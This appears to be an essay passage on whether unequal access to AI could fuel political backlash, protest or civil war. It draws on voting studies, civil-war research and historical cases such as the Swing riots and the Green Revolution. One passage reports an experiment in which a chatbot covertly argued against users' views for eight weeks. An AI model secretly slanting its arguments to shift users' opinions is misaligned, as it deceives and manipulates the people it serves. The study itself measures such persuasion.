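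Most people did not lose out from computers, however. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) combined surveys that followed British workers over time with data on how far their industries had digitalised between 1997 and 2017. As their industries digitalised, highly skilled workers became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support whichever party was in government. Labour governed until 2010, so supporting the governing party did not always mean supporting the Conservatives.

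The study follows individuals over time, which helps separate the effect of digitalisation from lasting differences between people. But industries that invest in computers may also be growing for other reasons, which could make their workers content with the government. Still, the study makes it plausible that people who gain from AI will defend the status quo. If there are many of them and they are more likely to vote, they could outweigh an electoral backlash from those who lose.

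### When graduates lose standing

Graduates benefited from computers, but AI can do much of the writing, analysis and programming they are paid for. They may also have expected more from their careers. Kurer and van Staalduinen use the term "status discordance" for the difference between the status people expected in childhood and the status they reached. Inglese (2025) argues in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* that graduates tend to see a good job as the reward for their effort, so worse prospects could feel like a broken promise. A graduate could feel this even while earning more than most people.

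*Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) tested whether graduates who feel threatened by automation vote as threatened factory workers do. It used a survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, which asked people how likely it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years. Graduates who thought this likely were more supportive of right-wing populist parties and less supportive of the left. Their views on social policy explained only a small part of the difference. Knotz suspects that authoritarian reactions to threat matter more, but did not measure them.

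That appears to conflict with the Western European research described earlier, in which people in occupations more exposed to AI leaned towards the mainstream right. But people in exposed occupations don't necessarily fear AI. A lawyer, for example, may expect to earn more because of it. Knotz's question identifies people who expect to be replaced, and some of them may be pessimistic about both politics and technology.

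*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found a weaker result in a newer survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. He grouped workers by whether they valued their job mainly for its pay, its meaning, its company or its status. Within each of these groups, people who thought AI more likely to take their job did not lean significantly more towards right-wing or populist parties. The largest estimate was about 10% higher odds of supporting such a party for each standard deviation of perceived threat, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By comparison, graduates had about 39% lower odds of supporting such a party than non-graduates.

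One possible reason for the difference is that people who expect AI to take their jobs no longer necessarily dislike it. Among people who expected to be replaced, 54% of those who worked mainly for status thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. The status-driven workers were also the least pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. These results don't fit well with the idea that people who care most about status will lead a backlash.

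Expected harm to a whole industry was more strongly related to discontent. In the British part of Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI would damage jobs in their industry were more likely to believe that the political and economic system was rigged, especially if they valued their job for its status or meaning. Among people who worked for pay or meaning, these fears were also associated with support for redistribution. This fits the earlier evidence that group grievances matter more for politics than personal ones, although pessimistic people may give negative answers to every question.

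An experiment can separate the effect of AI from the outlook of the people who fear it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age British adults to use generative AI. Using it made them more positive about the technology and did not make them more worried about their own jobs, but it also made them more supportive of progressive social policy. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* suggests that they may have been thinking of AI's effect on others. The experiment ran in mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted such tools, so reactions may be different now.

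Telling people how likely they are to lose their job to technology may not have much effect on how they vote. *Technology threats to employment issues and candidate and party* reports American experiments in which some participants learned this about their own job. The information did not explain which issues they wanted a candidate to prioritise.

### Being replaced and being outperformed

Losing a job to a machine and losing ground to a better-equipped colleague are different injuries. Jacobs's model of what a job is worth to someone helps to show why:

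value of a job = pay + meaning + company + status

Each part counts more the more the person cares about it. A designer whose employer replaces her with AI can lose all four. If she keeps her job while a colleague with better AI produces twice as much, she may at first lose only status, though her pay could suffer later if the colleague gets the promotions. Unemployment benefit would replace some of her pay if she lost her job, but she couldn't claim it while still employed.

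Replacing a whole department with AI could also have different political effects from giving some of its members better tools than others. Members who are all replaced have the same complaint and the same employer to blame, while unequal tools divide them.

| Source | What it measures | Type of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Gidron and Hall | People's own place on the social ladder | Low or falling status, whatever the cause |
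| Kurer | Staying in or leaving routine work | Fear of decline in jobs that machines can take over |
| *Who Is Left Behind?* | Position in the income distribution | Being overtaken, whatever the cause |
| Mutz and Morgan | Finances, opinions and votes in 2016 | Hardship and threats to a group's standing |
| Anelli and colleagues | Exposure to industrial robots | Displacement |
| Gallego and colleagues | Digitalisation of a worker's industry | None for the skilled workers, who gained |
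| Knotz | Belief that technology will replace one's job | Displacement |
| Jacobs | Belief that AI will replace one's job or harm one's industry | Displacement |
| Haslberger and colleagues | The effect of using generative AI | None, since nobody else had a better tool |

None of these studies measures what happens when a colleague has better AI. Researchers could study this at a large employer that gives advanced agents to some teams several months before others. They could ask everyone about their status and political views before and after, and see whether the teams left waiting changed more than similar teams at a company where nobody had the agents. If they did, researchers would also need to determine whether people were reacting to their colleagues' advantage or to a fear that the agents would soon replace them.

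### What parties offer these voters

Voters who feel they are losing status can only choose among the parties on offer. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches were about AI and work. Radical-right parties mostly joined the mainstream right in presenting AI as an opportunity, although earlier automation had helped them win votes. The radical left was the most likely to treat AI as a threat to workers and call for restrictions.

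Of the responses that politicians proposed, 55.2% involved investing in AI or supporting its adoption, 21.8% regulation and restriction, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation for workers. In an exploratory breakdown of the threats that politicians described, 53.1% concerned lost jobs and insecure incomes, while 14.8% concerned "falling behind in the AI economy", which could refer to either a country or a person. Chueri and Törnberg caution that these positions could change quickly if job losses become visible, and that the radical right could still turn insecurity about AI into a nationalist cause.

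## What turns grievance into protest or violence?

Most people who feel wronged never join a protest, a strike or an armed revolt. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how much grievances contribute to unrest. The evidence on civil war suggests that poverty and weak government matter more than inequality between individuals, but that inequality between ethnic groups can also raise the risk of war.

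### Grievance is common and revolt is rare

Gurr's theory of relative deprivation implied that people revolt where they feel most frustrated. In 1972 the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly objected that every society contains frustrated people. Even if revolt requires frustration, then, frustration can't explain why people revolt in one society and not in another.

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, built a theory on this objection. They were willing to assume that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement that has good organisation and the backing of some established elite. Movements would then grow or shrink with their money, volunteers and allies, whatever the level of discontent. (The quoted words come from two other sociologists, Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who called the assumption extreme.)

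One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The American Medical Association claimed that older people weren't complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, then organised them to support a bill already before Congress. Many older people needed help with medical bills, but that need had not produced a movement by itself.

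Organisation also helps to overcome free riding. If a campaign won free access to the best AI for every poor household, households that did nothing would benefit as much as those that marched, so each has a reason to leave the marching to others. An organisation can make taking part easier, or offer careers and other rewards to those who do. It can also recruit people who are already active elsewhere. When the Congress of Racial Equality sponsored a civil rights demonstration in Baltimore in 1961, many participants were also involved in other organisations, such as the NAACP.

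A movement's supporters don't have to share its grievance. McCarthy and Zald use the term "conscience constituents" for people who back a movement without expecting to benefit from it, such as northern white liberals in the southern civil rights movement. People who can't afford good AI might similarly get help from a foundation, a trade union or a political party looking for a cause. A skilled organiser might also persuade people to resent a gap that hadn't bothered them before.

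The theory relies heavily on left-wing American organisations. It also treats discontent as constant, so we can't use it to predict whether a large increase in discontent would lead to more protest.

### What predicts civil war

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) listed 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and killed at least 1,000 people each. They used data on 161 countries to estimate which conditions made a war more likely to start in a given year. Their main analysis leaves out 13 wars against colonial rule.

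Poverty was one of the best predictors of civil war. A country with $1,000 less income per person than another (in 1985 dollars) had 41% higher odds of a civil war starting each year. The chance of one starting within ten years was 18% for a poor country with an income of $573 per person, 11% for a country with the median income of $1,995, and 1% for a rich country with $9,505. The odds were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence than later, and higher in countries with mountains, large populations, oil exports or recent political instability.

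Fearon and Laitin found that income inequality did not predict civil war, either alone or alongside other factors. They used the Gini coefficient, which measures vertical inequality, or inequality among individuals or households regardless of group. Their inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries, so they could easily have missed a weak relationship. They also found that democracies were no less prone to civil war than other countries with similar incomes, and that discrimination against minority languages or religions was not associated with a higher risk.

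Fearon and Laitin think poverty matters mainly because poor countries tend to have weak armies, police and administrations. In a 2002 draft of the paper, they explain how this weakness makes guerrilla war possible. Rebels often number only a few hundred or a few thousand, so the government could defeat them easily if it knew who and where they were. Rebels survive if they can hide in rough country and local people don't inform on them. If they know a village well, they can threaten informers, so they don't need everyone's support. A small number of very angry people can therefore start a civil war in a weak state that a much larger number might be unable to start in a strong one.

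Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They argued that rebellion, like murder, requires both a motive and an opportunity. They studied 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. Their measures of motive included ethnic and religious divisions, a lack of political rights, and inequality of income and land. Their measures of opportunity included money from exports of raw materials, donations from emigrants, and low incomes, which make fighters cheaper to recruit. They cite the Russian civil war, in which soldiers, most of them peasants, deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because they could earn more at harvest time.

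In Collier and Hoeffler's data, average income was $1,645 per person in countries where a war was about to start, compared with $4,219 in countries that stayed at peace. Income inequality was almost identical, with Gini coefficients of 0.410 and 0.406. Adding measures of opportunity for rebellion to a model based on grievances significantly improved its predictions, but adding grievance measures to a model based on opportunities did not.

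However, low income can give people a grievance as well as an opportunity to rebel. A young man with no job may join a rebel army because he has little to lose, or because he is angry with the government for leaving him without work. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge this ambiguity and say they can't determine rebels' motives from their data. Fearon and Laitin found no effect of raw material exports in their data. The two studies agree that vertical inequality is a poor predictor of civil war, but neither shows that grievances are irrelevant.

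### Inequality between groups

A Gini coefficient doesn't show whether rich and poor people belong to different groups. Imagine two countries that each have two ethnic groups of two people, with incomes of 10, 10, 30 and 30. In the first country, each group has one member who earns 10 and one who earns 30, so both groups average 20. In the second, both members of one group earn 10 and both members of the other earn 30. The Gini coefficient is the same in both countries, but only the second has horizontal inequality, which is inequality between groups whose members share an identity.

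*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) argues that earlier studies missed the effect of inequality because they measured it between individuals rather than between groups. Members of an ethnic group can compare their group with others and resent its position. They also have networks through which leaders can recruit fighters and punish those who refuse to help. Free riding may be less of a problem in a civil war, because staying at home can be as dangerous as fighting.

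No survey records the income of every ethnic group in the world, so Cederman and colleagues estimated it from maps. They laid a map of where each group lives over a map of economic output, divided the output in each group's territory by the number of people there, and compared the result with the national average:

horizontal inequality = [ln(group's income per person ÷ national average income per person)]²

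The score is the square of the natural logarithm of a group's income divided by the average income. A group with exactly the average income scores zero. For a group with half the average, the logarithm is −0.69 and the score is 0.48. A group with a quarter of the average scores 1.92, four times as much. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a group with twice the average income also scores 0.48.

The main results cover the years 1991 to 2005. They exclude groups of fewer than 500,000 people, because the maps are unreliable for small populations. Groups far from the average were more likely to fight, even when Cederman and colleagues accounted for whether they had a share of political power. The study's main estimate implies the following odds of a war starting, compared with an otherwise similar group that has the average income:

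| Group's income compared with the average | Score | Odds of war starting |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 1 |
| Half or double | 0.48 | 2.3 times as high |
| A third or triple | 1.21 | 8 times as high |
| A quarter or four times | 1.92 | 28 times as high |

The last row is mostly an extrapolation, since the average score was only about 0.1. War was rare for any group, with 42 outbreaks in 3,967 years of group history, or about 1% a year. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 raises the risk to about 2.4% a year.

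Political exclusion also mattered. The odds of conflict were about 3.2 times as high for groups with no share of executive power as for groups that shared it. Exclusion and economic inequality each added to the risk independently.

In a separate test, both poorer and richer groups were more likely to fight than groups near the average. Richer groups may resent paying for poorer regions, and Cederman and colleagues mention Slovenia and Croatia, the rich parts of Yugoslavia. But richer groups can also afford more weapons, so the result doesn't show whether they fought because they felt wronged or because they had the means.

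The study has other weaknesses. The wealth data come only from 1990, and for countries such as Myanmar they are so crude that they show little difference between very unequal regions. Extending the analysis back to 1946 reduced the estimated effect of inequality by more than half, though it remained statistically significant. The effect appeared in wars over territory, such as attempts to secede, but not in wars for control of the central government, possibly because the method can only measure groups that live in particular places. The study also measured only wealth and power, not the resentment that the theory depends on.

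These results are consistent with the finding that poverty and weak states matter. National income still strongly predicted war in the analysis by Cederman and colleagues. The disagreement is about whether grievances also matter.

| | Fearon and Laitin | Collier and Hoeffler | Cederman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1945–1999 | 1960–1999 | 1991–2005 |
| What they compare | Countries | Countries | Ethnic groups |
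| Type of inequality | Vertical | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Does inequality predict civil war? | No | No | Yes |
| Does low national income predict it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because studies of groups are hard to compare with studies of countries, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) calculated group inequality for whole countries in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*. They found that it predicted civil war much better than the Gini coefficient did. This makes it less likely that the earlier results differed only because some studies compared groups and others compared countries.

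### Injustice, identity and efficacy

Protest is far more common than civil war, and psychologists can study it by asking people why they take part. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from earlier research on three possible reasons. People may feel that their group suffers an injustice, identify strongly with the group, or believe that it can succeed if it acts together, a belief psychologists call group efficacy.

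All three had medium-sized effects on collective action, which by the usual convention means a correlation of about 0.3, so each accounts for roughly 9% of the differences between people. Each effect was still medium-sized after the researchers allowed for the overlap between the three. Experiments also showed that the effects were at least partly causal. However, many of the studies measured whether people supported a protest or intended to join one, which is easier than turning up.

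In the model, identity motivates people directly and also strengthens the other two motives. Someone who identifies as a nurse is more likely to get angry about low pay for nurses and to believe that nurses can win a strike. Anger about an injustice predicted action better than merely recognising it. An identity that was already political, such as union member, predicted action better than an ordinary group identity, such as nurse.

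The model helps explain why resentment seldom leads to protest. If any of the three motives is weak, someone can reasonably stay at home. A tenant may be furious that the landlord has a better AI agent, but not think of tenants as a group or not believe that protest would change anything.

Perceived injustice and efficacy predicted action better when the disadvantage was incidental, such as an unpopular decision, than when it was structural, such as long-standing discrimination. Identity predicted action in both cases. Suddenly losing access to AI might therefore provoke more protest than never having had it. If a government blocked a popular assistant, or a company tripled the assistant's price overnight, millions of users would have the same complaint at once and know whom to blame.

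### Do people with poor AI access form a group?

People with weak AI assistants have no shared name and no well-known leaders. A few advocates, such as Frazier and Wheeler, have warned about unequal access, but they don't amount to a movement. Most people who lack good AI probably don't see that as part of their identity.

According to social identity theory, which van Zomeren and colleagues build on, people are less likely to fight for a disadvantaged group if they can leave it. Most Americans who use a free assistant can leave that group by paying for a better one, but the very poor can't, and neither can people whose language the best models handle badly.

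The access gap is more likely to cause conflict if it follows a division that already has political organisations. In the United States, it partly follows education and place. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, about 25% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less. Putting use in place of income in the formula for horizontal inequality gives a score of [ln(10 ÷ 25)]², or 0.84, which is higher than the score of an ethnic group with half the average income. An access gap between groups can therefore be wide even in a country where nearly everyone can get a free chatbot. The score doesn't imply the same risk of war as an equal score for income, since a person can go without AI at work and still earn a good living.

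People without degrees and people in rural areas already differ politically from graduates and city dwellers. Politicians who represent them could add AI to complaints about closed factories, poor schools and distant elites. The resulting movement might demand less AI for everyone, or higher taxes on those who profit from it. It probably wouldn't demand better AI, because many of these people don't want to use it.

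Ethnic and regional minorities fit the conditions for violence more closely. Some live in a distinct territory, speak their own language and have their own parties or armed groups. If the best models worked poorly in their language and the government used AI only in the majority's language, they could see the gap as one more sign of discrimination. There appear to be no worldwide data on AI access by ethnic group, so it is unclear how common such gaps are.

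The estimate by Cederman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much an AI gap could raise the odds of civil war. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% in most of a country but not at all in one small ethnic group. If the group's income was 80% of the average, it falls to about 73%, and the group's odds of war rise by about 9%. If it was 50% of the average, it falls to about 45%, and the odds rise by about 28%. The same AI gap therefore raises the odds more for a group that was already far behind. Even the larger increase is small compared with the effect of excluding a group from power, which roughly triples the odds. The calculation also assumes that inequality causes war, but the study found only a correlation.

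In the near future, AI could change incomes most in rich countries, where civil wars rarely start. Fearon and Laitin's 2002 draft describes the richest fifth of countries as "practically immune" to civil war, whatever their ethnic make-up. In many of the poorest countries, AI use is still below 10%, so most people there are alike in not using it. The risk of civil war may grow if a state already struggles to control its territory and AI enriches its capital while a poor region goes without.

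People could also mobilise over a gap they only expect. Jedlička compares reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If enough people believed that those without the best AI would soon be shut out for good, they might act before anyone could tell whether they were right. Governments or companies might then try to protect the best models from sabotage by reserving them for trusted users, which would make access less equal.

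### Frustrated graduates as leaders

Even an angry group with a strong identity needs people who can write, plan and organise. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin argues that these people are often frustrated elites. In *End Times* (2023), he describes "elite overproduction", in which many more people want powerful or prestigious positions than a society can offer. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead other discontented people.

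Small changes in the number of candidates or positions can greatly increase the number of people who miss out. If 12 people compete for ten positions, two miss out. If 15 compete, five miss out, so 25% more candidates means two and a half times as many people without a position. AI could have the same effect by removing positions. If it cuts the ten positions to eight while 12 people still want them, the number who miss out doubles to four.

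Turchin's earlier book *Ages of Discord* (2016) combines this idea with two others:

political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of state finances

Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a high value for one has little effect if another is close to zero. A country with many unemployed graduates but content workers and sound public finances should therefore stay calm. The theory combines grievance with opportunity, because a state that can't pay its police or army is easier to challenge.

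In 2010 Turchin predicted that the next decade would bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. American politics became more turbulent, but one correct forecast is weak evidence for a theory, especially one about cycles that last for generations. It is also hard to decide who belongs to the elite or wants to join it. Lenin and Fidel Castro had law degrees, but so did many people who never led a revolution. To test the theory, researchers would need to count the countries that had a surplus of graduates and stayed peaceful.

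Collier and Hoeffler found that countries where more boys attended secondary school had fewer civil wars. This doesn't contradict Turchin's argument about a surplus of university graduates, because a country can educate most of its boys and still have enough good jobs for them. Fearon and Laitin could not distinguish any effect of schooling from the effect of income.

The evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI makes Turchin's argument more relevant. Graduates who can't find the careers they trained for have time, organising skills and a reason to be angry. They are also the people most likely to use AI well. They would make capable leaders for a movement about jobs, but they have a less obvious reason to lead one about unequal access to AI, because that inequality may be one of the few advantages they have left. They might still include access among their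 demands if they needed poorer people's support.

### Surveillance and phones

AI can change how easy it is to organise or suppress a protest, even if it doesn't change how anyone feels. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest in China with government contracts to buy AI. After unrest in an area, its authorities bought more facial recognition technology, and those purchases appeared to reduce later unrest.

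The police buy more cameras where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less surveillance would be misleading. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software and were more likely to export their products, so one government's demand for control can help others obtain the same tools.

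The study doesn't show that people became more content, since they may have been just as angry but more afraid that the police would identify them. Facial recognition also works best for a state that has cameras, reliable records and enough police to act on a match. China had all of these, but many of the weak states where civil wars start don't.

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found that mobile phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns. They compared phone coverage with protests across the continent between 1998 and 2012. Phone companies might have built masts in places that were already more likely to protest, so the researchers used differences in lightning frequency, since lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Phones seem to have helped people learn how bad conditions were and whether others would join a protest.

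Phone coverage did not produce a similar increase in protest when the economy was doing well. Phones therefore made people more likely to act on a grievance, but did not substitute for one. This is good evidence against treating grievance and opportunity as rival explanations, since the effect of each seems to depend on the other.

AI assistants could make organising even easier. A small tenants' group could use one to translate leaflets, apply for a permit to march, answer volunteers' questions and find out which councillors might change their votes. But phones helped people in Africa organise partly because so many others had them. A person with an excellent AI agent can plan a march alone, but still needs other people to come.

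### Can AI persuade people to act?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters more here, because McCarthy and Zald count money among the resources essential to a movement. A campaign that could never afford canvassers might be able to raise money with AI.

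A donation takes much less commitment than a strike, however, and people in an experiment have already agreed to talk, while a political campaign first has to get their attention. A movement's opponents can also use AI canvassers. If both sides have excellent ones, some of their efforts will cancel out, and a large advantage may require a better model or many more conversations.

Covert persuasion by a chatbot changed people's views far less than open argument did in a study of 3,160 people, though people might worry more about being persuaded without noticing. The study is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after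 a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

The difference suggests that people need to engage with an argument before it has much effect. A company or government that secretly slants a popular assistant may therefore gain less than its critics fear. A one-point effect could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters and lasted until they voted. It would do much less to start an uprising, which requires people to take serious risks, not just change their minds slightly.

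### Do governments or their opponents gain more?

Whether grievance turns into protest or violence probably depends on how strong the government is and what its opponents want to do. A capable authoritarian government seems likely to gain more from AI than people who want to demonstrate against it. Demonstrators have to gather in public, where cameras can identify them, and fear of arrest can keep others away. Persuasive AI is little help to an opposition movement if the government controls which assistants people can use.

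AI could also help governments fight guerrillas, who depend on staying hidden. By combining phone records, satellite images and informers' reports, it could reveal who they are and where they sleep. Strong states would benefit most. In a weak state, the police might have an accurate list of suspects but lack the fuel to reach them, or they might use the list to extort money from innocent people. Fearon and Laitin warn that corrupt and brutal forces tend to drive people to join the rebels, and better surveillance could make such forces more brutal but no more competent.

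Opponents probably gain more from AI in democracies that limit surveillance and protect the right to protest. A local campaign can use AI for research and legal work that once required paid staff, which government departments already had. The gain would be largest for lawful activities, such as lobbying, fundraising and court challenges. AI could therefore increase backlash without increasing violence, especially if people find that lawful methods work.

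Sabotage takes only a handful of people, and with a capable AI agent they might break into computer systems that once required a team of experts. Governments can use AI to find and fix weaknesses, but they have many systems to protect, and an attack can succeed if just one of them fails.

People who want to protest about poor access to AI would have worse tools than both the government and other campaigners. Their best chance may be for an organisation with more resources to take up their cause, as happened for older Americans in the campaign for Medicare. That organisation would have its own priorities, and might use their anger to demand something other than better AI.

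## What happened when earlier technologies favoured some people over others?

Revolts have often followed the spread of a new technology, but this alone does not show that unequal technology causes conflict. *It's a Revolution All Right* (Critchfield, 1971) lists three upheavals that came after very large increases in harvests: the civil war in Pakistan, the fall of a government in Turkey and rural violence in the Philippines. Critchfield wrote that this did not look like a coincidence from the viewpoint of the UN's food agency in Rome.

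A list like this proves little because it leaves out the countries where nothing happened. Suppose 40 countries adopt better seeds and four of them have an upheaval within five years. If four of another 40 that didn't adopt the seeds also have one, the seeds made no difference, but a list of the first four would still look like a pattern. Davies's theory of revolutions had the same weakness.

A fairer comparison includes technologies that spread unequally without causing a revolt, such as electricity on American farms and home broadband. It also has to distinguish people who lacked a technology from people who lost their work to it.

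### Machine breaking in England

In March 1811, textile workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of a leader, Ned Ludd, who almost certainly never existed. The attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812 and recurred until 1816. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

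The Luddites had different complaints in different places. In Yorkshire, skilled men called croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, and new shearing frames threatened to replace them. In Nottinghamshire, knitters had worked on frames for generations, often renting them from the merchants who bought their stockings. They objected to employers who used the machines to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut pay. War with France had also closed export markets, and bread was expensive. Access to the technology didn't protect the Nottinghamshire knitters, because other people decided how much they earned from it.

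The Captain Swing riots, named after the signature on threatening letters to farmers, began in Kent in August 1830. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes them as the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

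Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farms for sale, and through farming surveys. They then compared 9,674 parishes. At least one riot broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine, compared with 13.6% of the others. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a machine therefore had no riot. The data include parishes without riots, which avoids the problem with Critchfield's list.

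Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by using differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soil. Heavy soil therefore discouraged threshing machines for reasons unrelated to how rebellious the local labourers were. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil had not predicted unrest before 1830.

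The soil comparison implies that each extra recorded machine led to more than six riots, which can't be literally true. Parishes averaged 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. At 6.4 riots per machine, the lower of the two main estimates, machines alone would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than the total. The likely reason is that the newspapers missed most machines. Among 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had appeared in an advertisement. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

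Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. Landowners had also been enclosing common land, where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Threshing machines were more strongly associated with riots in districts with more enclosure, where labourers had fewer other means of support. The association was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. Labourers near a town could look for other work, which Hirschman called "exit", instead of protesting, which he called "voice". These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

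In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said someone will always throw a match, but the question is why the forest is dry. The comparison fits the bad harvest better than it fits the machines, which both fuelled unrest by cutting winter incomes and gave rioters a target.

The army put down the revolt, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities did not carry out. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working-paper version of the article, reported that the areas affected by the riots adopted and patented less new technology for decades afterwards. The published article omits this result, so the finding deserves less weight.

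Labourers wanted the threshing machines gone and their winter wages back. Landowners and large farmers had the machines and labourers did not, but this unequal access was not the complaint. A labourer with no land had no grain of his own to thresh, so a subsidised machine would have been useless to him.

### The Green Revolution in India

The closest historical parallel to unequal access to AI may be the Green Revolution, because better-off farmers were the first to get a technology that made them more productive. In the mid-1960s the Indian government began promoting new varieties of wheat and rice that produced much larger harvests. These varieties needed reliable irrigation and a lot of fertiliser, so the government concentrated on districts that already had water.

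Frankel (1971) warned in *India's Green Revolution* that growing disparities might eventually undermine political stability in the countryside. In *Economic Policy and Political Gains*, Torri summarises Frankel's findings from five districts in different states.

| Group | Wheat land | Rice land | Effect of the new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large farmers | 20 acres or more | 10 acres or more | Could afford wells and fertiliser, and gained most |
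| Middle farmers | 10 to 20 acres | 5 to 10 acres | Gained something, but went heavily into debt |
| Small farmers and tenants | Under 10 acres | Under 5 acres | Could rarely use the seeds; many tenants lost their land |
| Landless labourers | None | None | Gained work and pay at first, then lost part of the gain |

Farmers could buy the seeds in any quantity, but other parts of the technology were too large for small farms. Even the smallest tube well, a deep well with a pump, watered 20 to 25 acres. Until 1966, lenders considered only farmers with at least 20 acres creditworthy. Tenants could be worse off than before, because the seeds made land more valuable and owners took it back to farm themselves.

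Farm labourers in Ludhiana, a district in Punjab, traditionally received one-twentieth of the harvest as pay. Landowners tried to cut this to one-fortieth, arguing that their own investment had produced the larger harvests, and the two sides ended up at one-thirtieth. Frankel estimated that the labourers' real income still rose by about 25%. If that income came only from their share of the crop, a harvest of 100 sacks would have grown to about 188. The labourers' part would have risen from 5 sacks to 6.25, and the landowner's from 95 to about 181, before paying for fertiliser.

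The labourers were therefore better off than before but further behind the landowners. The landowners resented the bargaining too. They stopped letting labourers take fodder from the fields, withdrew interest-free loans and decided to mechanise the harvest as soon as they could. Rich and poor villagers had owed each other unequal favours, but now they began to divide along class lines.

In 1969 India's Home Ministry warned in a confidential report that a bad season could lead to "an explosive situation in the rural areas". Some of the places where the seeds had done best, including Punjab and Thanjavur in the south, were already centres of unrest. Violence came from the winners as well as the losers. In December 1968, during a dispute over farm wages in Kilvenmani, a village in the Thanjavur region, a landlords' gang burned 44 people to death, most of them women and children from labourers'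 families.

A wider revolt did not follow. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a landslide in 1971. Torri suggests that larger harvests had helped the whole economy, high government prices kept landowners happy, and organised discontent remained local. Gandhi had also presented herself as the champion of the poor, and her government extended credit to farmers with as little as five acres. The bad season came in 1972, with the worst drought in ten years. Students led the mass protests that broke out in Gujarat and Bihar in 1974, and their main complaints were prices and corruption.

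#### The farmers who gained

The clearest political effect came from farmers who benefited. *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (Dasgupta, 2018) argues that the new seeds helped end the Congress party's long dominance by strengthening farmers whom it had kept out of power. The study compares support for Congress before and after the seeds arrived, in districts that were more and less suitable for growing them. If the seeds mattered, support should have fallen most in the suitable districts, and only after the seeds arrived.

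ThePrint's *Game-changing Green Revolution may have led to Congress party's decline in India*, an extract from the study, explains the mechanism. The main winners, roughly 30% of the population, were farmers of lower and intermediate castes who owned enough land to use the seeds. They had new money to spend on politics, and new reasons to care about it because the government controlled the price of their grain and much of their fertiliser, credit and electricity. Congress's leaders were mostly urban and upper-caste, so these farmers turned to parties of their own. The new parties became an important part of the coalition that in 1977 gave Congress its first defeat in a national election.

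Dasgupta also examined years with good rain, which made farmers richer without changing what they needed from the government. Good rain did not have the same effect on elections, so more money alone was probably not enough to cause it. In a 2013 poster, *Development and Dominant Parties*, Dasgupta had given more weight to income, arguing that richer voters would be more expensive for Congress to buy.

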